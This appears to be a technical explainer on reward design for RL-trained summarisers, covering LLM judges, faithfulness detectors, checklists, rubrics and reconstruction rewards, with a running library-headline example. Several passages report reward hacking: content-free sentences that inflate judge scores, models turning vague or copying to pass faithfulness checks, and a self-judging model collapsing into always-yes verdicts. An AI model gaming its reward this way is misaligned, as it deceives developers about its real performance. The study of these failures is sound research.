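The best-known test of this kind of reward uses exam questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems in their data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, as did 45.4 per cent of questions from a wide range of subjects. The answer to one psychology question, for example, is "Self-awareness guidance", which a student could word in many ways. The researchers replaced the rule with a judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the model's response, then decides whether the answers match.

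The 2026 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reports training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 college-level questions and testing it on 6,000 others. One judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts, so it needed no human labels. These verdicts were collected while a model was undergoing reinforcement learning, which exposed the small judge to the untidy answers such a model produces. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers for GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The model scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after supervised training on the reference answers.

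| Algorithm | Rule | 72B judge, yes or no | 72B judge, probability | 7B judge, yes or no | 7B judge, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 30.3 |

Probabilities beat yes-or-no verdicts in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent with the rule but rose from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent with the small judge's probabilities.

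It's less clear that partial credit explains the gain. The yes-or-no reward was one random draw from the judge's probabilities, so using the probabilities directly also removes noise. On 3,000 answers to mathematics problems, about 91 per cent of the small judge's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so few answers received much partial credit. Probabilities also did no better overall than yes-or-no verdicts in the mathematics experiments. With the small judge and GRPO, the average was 64.0 per cent for probabilities and 64.8 per cent for yes-or-no verdicts.

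The 72B model also marked the test answers, so the trained models may have partly learned to produce answers it accepts. Its marks matched people's on 92.9 per cent of 500 answers, so a large distortion is unlikely. Still, the advantage over the rule was much smaller on benchmarks outside the training data. A model trained with the small judge scored 50.6 per cent on mathematics and 34.0 per cent on general reasoning, compared with 49.6 and 31.7 per cent for one trained with the rule.

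A graded score also needs a suitable judge. With a 7B judge that had not learned from the larger one, accuracy dropped to 10.9 per cent under REINFORCE and 0.3 per cent under RLOO, both below the starting point. Su and colleagues explain that small models can give correct answers very low probabilities even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. Under GRPO, accuracy with the same judge was 27.1 per cent, perhaps because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The 2025 version also includes a graded rule based on word overlap between answer and reference. It reached 41.7 per cent on mathematics, compared with 57.2 per cent for the pass-or-fail rule, so making a reward continuous can make it worse.

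For the multi-subject questions, these judges compared answers with references averaging about four words. Checking a summary against an article is harder, because the relevant sentence could be anywhere in the article and the judge has to notice claims that the article doesn't contain.

### How accurate faithfulness judges are

Judges are much less reliable on summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors with human labels on four datasets. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faithful summaries a detector passes and the percentage of unfaithful ones it catches. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows averages over the four datasets. For the prompted models, the whole-summary figure comes from the better of two prompts.

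| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1, a specialised model with 110 million | 67.1 | 65.8 |

Splitting summaries into claims lowered the larger models' accuracy, but the prompts also differed, so the splitting may not be the only cause. The specialised 7-billion-parameter model came close to much larger ones. In a comparison by Oomen and colleagues on five datasets, it scored 76.1 per cent, ahead of their own claim-based system at 74.6 and GPT-4o at 72.6. A developer who needs millions of scores might reasonably choose it.

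Accuracy was lowest on *FaithBench*, where the best detector reached 68.8 per cent. The benchmark uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed, so this figure reflects performance on hard cases more than on typical ones. Tamber and colleagues raised it to 84.0 per cent by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations. This method could suit reinforcement learning, which produces many summaries of each article, but people would first have to annotate some summaries of every training article.

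Newer judges look better, though the measures differ. Atasoy and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini agreed with human labels on 86.0 per cent of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.7 per cent. On the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, the figures were 88.7 and 86.9 per cent. These are plain accuracies, and only 18.4 per cent of the SummEval summaries were unfaithful, so a judge that passed every summary would have scored 81.6 per cent. The QAGS-C results are more informative because about half the summaries in that dataset were unfaithful.

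Some of the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes in the labels. Two of the researchers reviewed disagreements between the models and the labels. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 per cent of the time on QAGS-C and 87 per cent on SummEval. They could see the models' explanations, which could have swayed them, but the manual checks by Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Both judges are small models from 2025, so the figures probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

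If a summary passes only when the judge finds every sentence faithful, a longer faithful summary is more likely to fail by mistake. In the hand-checked sample that Zhang and colleagues used, the best judge was wrong on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst on up to 29 per cent. If a judge wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten, and its errors are independent, a faithful summary of eight sentences passes only 43 per cent of the time.

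### Biases and ways to fool a judge

Random errors slow training, but systematic errors are worse because a model can learn to exploit them. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried several tricks on six scorers. One was to add a sentence with no factual content, such as a statement that the summary agrees with the document. On average, this raised the scores of an entailment method and three specialised models by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. In one example, which the researchers picked for effect, the score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Adding random sentences from the source to an unfaithful summary also raised most scores, as the arithmetic for B would suggest.

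These tricks hardly affected the sixth scorer, a prompted GPT-4o-mini, but it tended to rely on what it had already learned. The researchers also tested it on ConflictBank, an existing dataset that includes Wikipedia articles rewritten to support false claims. In 3.1 per cent of cases with these rewritten articles, it scored a true but unsupported summary above one that matched the document, up from 0.2 per cent with unaltered documents. The rate is low, but news is likely to contradict what a model learned earlier. A judge whose training data describe the Elm Street library as open might score B too highly.

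The order in which a judge reads items (position bias) and their length (verbosity bias) can also skew its scores. *HalluScan* uses explicit criteria for each grade and shuffles the claims to reduce both. A judge might also favour summaries by its own model family. A small check by Tamber and colleagues found no sign of this, as Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for fewest hallucinations, while two other judges ranked it first.

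For GRPO, a judge mainly has to rank summaries of the same article correctly. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pairs of summaries that differ by one deliberate error, much like B and the editor's reference. The scorers that best separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in general tended not to be the ones that most consistently gave the altered version a lower score. A developer choosing a judge for GRPO should probably pay more attention to consistency on such pairs than to overall accuracy.

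None of these tests involves a model that is learning to raise its faithfulness score. Such a model can raise its score even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a summary that copies the article or makes almost no claims is still faithful.

### Training a summariser on entailment

Roit and colleagues, at Google and Bar-Ilan University, showed in 2023 what happens when a summariser trains on such a score. They used XSum, a dataset of 200,000 BBC articles in which the first sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Earlier research had found that the source entails only about 20 per cent of these references, so a model trained to imitate them learns to make things up. The team started from a model trained this way and continued with reinforcement learning. The total reward for a summary y of an article x was

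$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first term comes from an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. The logarithm penalizes confident rejections heavily. The penalty is 0.01 at an entailment probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The second term is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and α sets its weight.

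The team trained a version with α = 0.2 and a looser one with α = 0.1, which also sampled its summaries more randomly. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each summary of 100 test articles, and they had to answer no for any slight flaw. These are the results for the largest model:

| Measure | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
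| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens also found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The classifier was far more lenient than the human raters, but there is little sign that the looser version learned to exploit it, since the classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the human raters' figure by 29. Most of the remaining errors were ones the classifier had missed from the start, such as names and job titles that weren't in the article. ROUGE-L fell as the summaries improved, which is unsurprising because people judged only 23.6 per cent of the references to be fully supported.

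The summaries became shorter and vaguer during training. The model did not resort to copying whole passages, and a measure similar to the average length of copied runs rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a change during training had reversed the classifier's verdict, usually from fail to pass. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something more general, so that two astronauts who "landed in Florida" became astronauts who "returned to Earth". The human raters liked the results, perhaps because the starting summaries contained so many invented details that losing some was an improvement. A model that already wrote faithful summaries would gain less from leaving details out.

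Model size also affected summary length. With α = 0.2, the two larger models kept their summaries at nearly the original length. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, produced summaries about half as long as the references while its entailment rate kept rising. The researchers suggest that a larger starting model assigns lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty does more to prevent them.

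## Partial credit from lists of separate checks

A faithfulness score doesn't reward a model for including the important facts, and when Roit and colleagues trained a model on entailment, its summaries became vaguer. A judge's overall verdict on whether a summary is good covers accuracy, coverage, length and style at once, so a "no" doesn't show which of them failed. A checklist instead asks several narrow yes-or-no questions, and the share of yes answers becomes the reward.

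Checklist items come from the prompt or the source and stay fixed during training, so padding the summary doesn't add any. Padding can add claims to a claim fraction, because those claims come from the summary itself.

### A checklist for the library headlines

Four questions are enough for the library example:

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say the library will close? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
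| Does it give repair costs as the reason? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the article support everything it says? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it at most ten words long? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

A now ranks first and C second, a much better ranking than ROUGE-L's. But the false headline B ties with the empty headline D, because the average counts a false claim the same as a missing one.

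Dash and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, call training on such a reward Soft-RLVR. If a checklist has K items and Jₖ is the judge's verdict on item k (1 for yes, 0 for no), the reward is

$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k$$

A language model writes a checklist for each prompt before training starts. It is told to list only questions essential to a correct response, with the most important first. Most checklists had five to eight items. During training, the judge gets the prompt, the response and one question at a time. These experiments used groups of eight responses, which meant 40 to 64 judge calls for most prompts.

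The quality of the list matters a lot, and Dash and colleagues describe several ways it can go wrong. An item can demand something the prompt never asked for ("Is the response engaging?") or combine two requirements in one question, and the list can miss a requirement altogether. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that overlapping items can also distort the total. In the library example, adding "Does it mention repairs?" would give B a second point for the same words. B would then score 3/5, level with C. In the checklists that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines, 11.3 per cent of the items were duplicates and another 7.2 per cent concerned formatting.

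For a summary, the prompt may be no more than "summarise this article", so the checklist has to come from the article. Whoever writes the checklist then decides which facts matter, as the editor did for the reference summary, but the model can at least get credit for stating those facts in any wording.

### What averaging gains and what partial credit costs

Dash and colleagues analyse when a checklist gives a better training signal than one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. Their ideal reward is strict success, which is 1 if the response satisfies every item and 0 otherwise. They compare the update each reward produces with the update the ideal would produce. For any one response, these updates differ only in size and sign, so the rewards can be compared by their expected squared distance from the ideal.

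Averaging reduces the random part of this error. A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, and the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K). With four items, the maximum falls from 1/4 to 1/16.

The cost of the checklist is that it pays for incomplete responses. Let p′ be the probability that the judge passes a satisfied item and q′ the probability that it rejects an unsatisfied one. If a failing response satisfies a share Δ of its items, its expected reward is 1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ, although the ideal is 0. An overall judge that rejects failing responses with probability q gives a reward of 1 the rest of the time, so its expected squared error is 1 − q. The theorem therefore guarantees that the checklist does at least as well on a failing response if

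$$\big(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1-q$$

For a response that satisfies every item, the condition is that the judge recognises a satisfied item at least as reliably as it recognises a complete response.

Headlines B and D each satisfy two of the four items. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both satisfied and unsatisfied items, the left side is (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5)² + 1/16 = 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. The guarantee holds only if an overall judge would wrongly pass at least 31 per cent of such failing answers. The threshold depends heavily on how much of the list the response satisfies:

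| Items satisfied out of 4 | Expected reward | Overall judge must wrongly pass at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 7.25% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 15.25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31.25% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 55.25% |

A longer checklist lowers these thresholds only slightly. When a response satisfies half the items, the squared bias is 0.25 however many items there are, so the threshold can't fall below 25 per cent. For a nearly complete response such as C, the guarantee holds only if the overall judge is wrong more than half the time.

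These thresholds are slightly too high because they use 1/(4K), which is the variance for a judge that is guessing. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on each item, or 0.0225 on the average of four. On B and D, the checklist would then do better than any overall judge that wrongly passes more than about 27 per cent.

### When the judge's errors are related

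All of this assumes that the judge's errors on different items are independent. In general, the variance of the reward is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{J}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\Big(\sum_{k}\text{Var}(J_k) + 2\sum_{k<l}\text{Cov}(J_k,J_l)\Big)$$

and the covariance terms are positive if a judge that is lenient on one item tends to be lenient on the others. Suppose the judge passes all four items for B on one reading in ten, rejects all four on another one in ten, and is right about all of them otherwise. It is still right 90 per cent of the time on each item, but B's reward is now 1, 0 or 0.5, and its variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.05. This is still below the cautious bound of 0.0625, so the 31 per cent threshold survives in this example. But extra items no longer help. With 40 items, half of them satisfied, independent errors would give a variance of about 0.002, while errors shared in this way would still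 give 0.05.

Real judges may vary little when they score the same answer repeatedly. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge scored each of ten fixed solutions ten times, and its verdicts on individual criteria agreed 98.3 per cent of the time. Such a judge would repeat most of its errors, so asking it the same question again would not remove them. Asking different questions can still help if its errors on them have unrelated causes.

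Another option is to use several judges, but simply averaging their scores may not be enough. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and found that the choice of judge alone substantially affected the results. A simple average of the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. An average that gave more weight to confident judges and left out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did beat it.

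### Results on instruction following

Dash and colleagues ran their main experiments on Command R7B, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using 56,339 prompts with requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word. A program can check all of these requirements, but the training reward came only from generated checklists and a language-model judge. IFEval, the test benchmark, has 541 prompts with the same 25 types of requirement.

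The model's IFEval score rose from 73.89 to 84.20 per cent with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.00 per cent with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact program checks raised it to 88.92 per cent, so the imperfect checks achieved about three-quarters of that gain with the larger judge. There was no sign of damage to other skills. With the larger judge, the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose from 87.60 to 90.20 per cent, although the training data contained no mathematics. Supervised training on responses written by the 120-billion-parameter model did worse, reaching 81.93 per cent on IFEval and lowering the MATH500 score to 83.60 per cent.

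A second set of shorter runs varied the checklist and the judge separately. These are the IFEval scores after 200 training steps:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| True requirements from the dataset | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The exact program checks reached 87.20 per cent at this point. With the true requirements, the small judge did better than the large judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, so a good list seems to help more than a judge six times the size. But the judge can't be too weak. When the starting model judged DeepSeek-R1's items, the score was 73.83 per cent, no better than before training.

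The checklist scored higher than one overall verdict when the small judge was used, at 84.20 per cent against 80.80, but slightly lower with the large judge, at 85.00 per cent against 85.58.

Measured error rates help to explain this pattern:

| Rate | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete responses passed by the overall verdict | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| Failing responses wrongly passed by the overall verdict | 33.8% | 29.1% |
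| Satisfied items passed | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Unsatisfied items wrongly passed | 28.3% | 28.8% |

The checklist is much better at recognising good responses, which probably accounts for most of its benefit. But the rates for the overall verdict are low partly because the standards differ. An overall judge may reject a list of science-fiction books because it classifies their genre differently, even when the list meets every requirement a program can check.

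The theory offers less support on failing responses. Dash and colleagues report that, with either judge, the bias from partial credit was small enough to meet their condition for 81.5 per cent of the responses they sampled. But at the measured rates, a failing response meets that condition only if it satisfies less than about 9 per cent of its items with the small judge, or 0.5 per cent with the large one. Almost all of the 81.5 per cent must therefore have passed every item or failed every item, and partial credit makes no difference for such responses.

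The theorem also leaves out the size of the differences between rewards, which matters because GRPO uses only those differences within a group. At the small judge's measured rates, a complete response scores on average 0.30 more than a half-complete one with the checklist, but only 0.14 more with the overall verdict. The checklist gives the half-complete response too much reward but still separates the two better. With the large judge, the gap is 0.29 with the checklist and 0.26 with the overall verdict. Between a complete response and one that satisfies three-quarters of its items, the large judge's gap is 0.14 with the checklist and, if its error rate is the same for all failing responses, still 0.26 with the overall verdict. This fits the finding that the overall verdict caught up when the judge improved.

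*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) also found that rewarding separate criteria in GRPO led to the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The two alternatives were a pass-or-fail mark for the answer, which gave mostly zeros, and a single grade on a scale, which was noisy.

Some of the extra judge calls may also be avoidable. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate one underlying level of quality, much as some exams estimate a student's ability, instead of adding up points. The method can then pick the most informative criteria. With half of the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them.

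### A model that judges itself

A separate judge takes up memory and computation, so Dash and colleagues also tried using the model being trained as its own judge, a version they call Soft-SVeRL. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps while the measured reward rose.

With a separate judge, a model can raise its reward only by changing its responses. When the same parameters write and judge the responses, training can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Eventually the judge outputs yes for almost every item on almost every response, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. All the responses in a group then get nearly the same reward, so the model has little to learn from. Even before the collapse, the model may judge its own responses poorly, because the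 ones it is most likely to write may also be the ones it is most likely to overrate.

To remedy this, the model also trains as a judge on items with known labels, and on its own recent responses where repeated verdicts mostly agree. It answers each checklist question several times to make the reward less noisy. A penalty makes the judge answer yes less often on responses that failed at least one item.

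After 100 steps with three votes per item, labelled examples and a strong penalty, the IFEval score was 74.77 per cent. Weakening the penalty to a fifth of its strength raised the score to 75.56. Adding the model's own recent responses raised it to 76.27, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.02. A strong penalty probably lowers the score because it also acts on correct verdicts. Headline C fails one of four items, so the penalty would push the judge towards "no" on the three it satisfies.

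The final gain is about three points, compared with more than ten from a separate judge in the longer runs. This is still better than using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, which produced no gain. But the method requires outside supervision, because it needs labelled examples to keep the judge reliable.

### Half complete and half true

The theorem treats any reward for an incomplete response as an error. This suits IFEval, where a response that breaks one requirement has not followed the prompt. For a summary, whether partial credit is an error depends on the item being checked. A summary with five of an article's six main points is more useful than one with three, but a strict rule would fail both. If the developer wants to reward partial completion, the ideal reward for a half-complete summary is 0.5, which is also the expected reward from a judge that is right 90 per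 cent of the time. The bias disappears and only the variance of 0.0225 remains, so the theorem undervalues checklists that measure coverage.

Faithfulness is different because a headline that gets the council and the repair costs right but reverses the decision is less than half as useful as a true one, and may be worse than no headline. Strict success therefore seems the better target for B.

GRPO can make this problem worse. Suppose a group contains B and three headlines like "mayor opens new hospital", which satisfy only the length limit and score 0.25 each. B's score of 0.5 gives it an advantage of +1.73, so training strongly reinforces a false headline because the others are even worse. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem in models that search the web for answers. When few responses in a group are correct, as often happens early in training, giving every response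 partial credit can give wrong answers positive advantages. The paper addresses this by adding partial credit only to responses with the correct final answer.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) provides the clearest evidence against partial credit. It trained models to follow complex instructions, using the same kind of checklist but calculating the reward in different ways. Rewarding only complete success gave an overall score of 58.1, rewarding the share of items satisfied gave 53.6, and an equal mixture gave 55.7. The evaluation also required a response to satisfy every criterion, which favored the strict reward. These results don't contradict the gains that Dash and colleagues found, because their comparison was with a single overall verdict, not with a reward that required every separate item to be satisfied. But they do suggest that partial credit is a poor choice when the developer wants complete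 success, provided the model succeeds often enough to learn from a strict reward.

Even a well-chosen average discards information. The judge's verdicts show that headline C lacks a reason, but GRPO receives only 0.75 and applies the same advantage to every word. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) criticises this ambiguity and tries to link individual criteria to individual tokens.

### Criteria drawn from technical documents

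Rubrics, which are weighted checklists, can also come from source documents. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection into roughly 100,000 questions, each with a passage from the document and five to ten weighted criteria. The judge awards between zero and full weight on each criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum.

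The model being trained sees only the question, while the judge also sees the passage. The judge can therefore use the passage as an answer key, and the model can't score well by copying from it. In summarisation, the model has to see the source, so this protection is lost.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in groups of 32 responses. On questions kept out of training, the starting model earned 26.1 per cent of the available reward, a version with supervised training on the same collection earned 41.8 per cent, and the GRPO version earned 71.7 per cent. It also improved on four benchmarks unrelated to the documents:

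| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53 | 85.44 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06 | 52.88 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22 | 33.93 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset) | 24.24 | 32.32 |

GPQA questions have four options, and the starting model scored at chance, so some of the large science gains could come from better handling of the question format. The jump to 71.7 per cent is also hard to interpret because the same judge scored both training and test responses. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reward hacking. They had no human check on the judge and reported a single training run. They also didn't compare the rubric with one overall grade from the same judge, so the experiment shows that training on rubrics can work but not that the separate criteria were responsible.

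Like Dash and colleagues, they argue that averaging over criteria reduces noise. With unequal weights, the reduction depends on the effective number of criteria, (Σw)² / Σw². Weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9, so these four criteria reduce noise about as much as two equally weighted ones. The argument again requires independent errors, which seems less plausible here because the judge scores all the criteria in one output, where each score can influence the next.

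This design has a further gap when applied to summaries. No weight can be negative, so a false statement lowers the score only if a criterion covers it. A response could satisfy every criterion and still contain an invented fact. A summary rubric would need an item like the third question in the library checklist, which covers everything in the headline.

### Training faithfulness on questions with known answers

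Another approach is to train on a different task that is easier to check. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CANOE, a system that trains models to answer short questions about a passage in the hope that their summaries will also become more faithful.

Each training example starts from a fact in the public database Wikidata, such as the country where Super Mario originated. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question around the fact, and the database supplies the answer. The 10,000 examples include 2,000 simple passages, 2,000 that require combining up to four facts, and 1,000 that mix in unrelated passages. The other 5,000 contain a deliberately false fact. If the passage says that Super Mario comes from France, the correct answer is "France", so the model can't rely on what it already knows.

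The model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. Three checks, each worth one point, make up the reward:

- The short answer exactly matches the known answer.
- The model can still produce the known answer when it sees its own long answer in place of the passage.
- The output follows the required format.

The second check tests the long answer indirectly. The model again helps score itself, but here leniency wouldn't raise the reward, because its answer has to match a fixed string.

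The training carried over to summarisation. On 1,000 XSum articles, the share of summaries in which a specialised checker found no unsupported statement rose from 64.2 to 74.4 per cent for Llama-3-Instruct-8B, and from 63.4 to 72.4 per cent for Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B. GPT-4o scored 80.7 per cent. The summaries don't appear to have become worse in other ways, as GPT-4o's quality score for the Llama model's summaries rose from 70.9 to 85.8.

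The long answer was essential, because the Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO on the short questions alone learned to copy pieces of the source even when asked for a longer text. Its average quality score on three longer tasks, including summarisation, fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, whereas the full method raised it to 79.7. The faithfulness checker became useless on the copied outputs because copied fragments count as faithful. The false passages also helped, since replacing them with true ones lowered average faithfulness on the longer tasks from 74.6 to 69.7 per cent.

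The second check tests only one fact, though. A long answer that names the right country and then invents a release date would still pass, as would a copy of the whole passage. The faithfulness gains suggest that the model learned a more general habit of following the source, but the reward doesn't require this.

### Rebuilding the source from the summary

In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test a summary by how well another model can reconstruct the source from it. Their summariser shortens an AI agent's working history, such as web searches or edits to a program, so that the agent doesn't have to reread everything at each step.

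The system divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, which does not change during training, sees the summary and the remaining blocks and tries to write the missing ones. A judge then compares each reconstructed block with the original. Precision p is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports, and recall r is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers. The reward for a summary S is

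$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where Ω is the set of hidden blocks, |S| is the summary's length and L_max is the maximum length. Each hidden block works like a checklist item with a graded answer, and nobody has to write the list.

In the library example, suppose the system hides "to close the Elm Street library in June". With headline A or C, the second model could recover the closure but not the street or the month. With D, it would have to guess, and the visible words "rather than pay $4 million for repairs" make closure a reasonable guess. B would point it towards "open", so B could score below D, whereas the simple checklist could not tell them apart.

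SumOne's summariser has 2 billion parameters and trained on about 5,000 histories. The researchers compared it with the same model before training, and with a version that used the same data and length penalty but got its reward from a judge's direct assessment of the summary. The first two columns show how well an agent performed with each kind of memory, and the third tests recall of long conversations:

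| Memory | DeepSearchQA (web search) | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | LongMemEval-S (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summariser before training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on direct assessment | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

This is good evidence for replacing a vague question with specific tests, because only the reward differed between the last two rows. Reconstruction did better on all three overall scores, and direct assessment reduced recall below its starting point. However, direct assessment did better on questions about updated facts, scoring 0.71 to reconstruction's 0.43. On the programming tasks, SumOne's summaries were 31 per cent as long as the history, up from 23 per cent before training, so some of the improvement there may come from longer summaries.

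On web search, an agent using SumOne cost 22 per cent as much to run as one with the full history. On programming, the figure is 58 per cent in the paper's text, but about 25 per cent when calculated from its cost table ($0.071 against $0.286 per task).

A reconstruction reward works better for an agent's memory than for a news summary. An agent may need almost any earlier detail, so counting every hidden block equally makes sense. A newspaper reader wants the important facts, but this reward would give the vote count as much weight as the closure if both took the same number of words.

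## Weighted sums and what the weights do

Overlap, faithfulness and checklist scores each miss something, so developers often train on several at once. GRPO needs one number for each output, and the simplest way to get it is a weighted sum. If w is the weight on overlap, between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = w \times \text{overlap} + (1-w) \times \text{faithfulness}$$

With ROUGE-L as the overlap score, whole-summary verdicts for faithfulness and w = 0.5, the library headlines get these rewards:

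| Candidate | Overlap | Faithfulness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "officials will shut the library rather than pay for repairs" | 0.111 | 1 | 0.556 | −0.23 |
| B: "council votes to open library over repair costs" | 0.875 | 0 | 0.438 | −0.91 |
| C: "council votes to close library" | 0.769 | 1 | 0.885 | +1.68 |
| D: "the vote was held on Monday" | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.55 |

The false headline B ranked first on ROUGE-L alone and now ranks last, which is a clear improvement. But training would reinforce only C. A is true and gives the reason for the closure, yet its reward is below the group's average, so training would make it less probable.

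### Changing the weight

These are the advantages at other weights:

| Candidate | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.45 | +0.10 | −0.54 | −0.81 |
| B | −1.70 | −1.39 | −0.22 | +0.76 |
| C | +0.88 | +1.43 | +1.68 | +1.20 |
| D | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.92 | −1.15 |

A gets a positive advantage only if w is below about 0.43, and the nearly empty D also gets one if w is below about 0.36. Between those values, training would reinforce A and C and discourage B and D. This is probably what a developer wants, but the range is narrow and would be different for another article. Above about 0.57, the false B scores higher than the true A, and above about 0.63, training reinforces B.

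No choice of weights ranks A above C. Both are faithful, so C's higher overlap gives it the higher total whenever overlap has any weight. Ranking A first would require another score, such as a checklist item for the reason.

With whole-summary verdicts, an unfaithful summary cannot outscore a faithful one as long as w is at most 0.5, because the faithful summary scores at least 1 − w and the unfaithful one at most w. Partial credit removes this guarantee. If B gets 0.5 for faithfulness because half its claims are supported, it outscores A whenever w is above about 0.40. At w = 0.5, B's advantage is then +0.21, and A's falls to −0.68.

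### Weight times spread

The weights in the formula are not the weights that GRPO applies. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a score affects the advantages only through its differences within the group. Let σₒ and σ_f be the standard deviations of overlap and faithfulness within the group, and let zₒ and z_f be an output's z-scores, meaning its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. The advantage is then

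$$A_i = \frac{w\,\sigma_o\, z_{o,i} + (1-w)\,\sigma_f\, z_{f,i}}{\sigma_r}$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the combined reward. Each z-score is multiplied by its weight times its spread, and this product is the score's effective weight.

In the library example the spreads are similar, 0.387 for overlap and 0.433 for faithfulness, so equal weights have nearly equal effects. Real summaries of one article usually differ much less in overlap. Suppose eight summaries have overlap scores with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the judge passes six of them. The verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.433, so at w = 0.5 faithfulness has about eleven times the influence of overlap. Equal influence would require w = 0.92.

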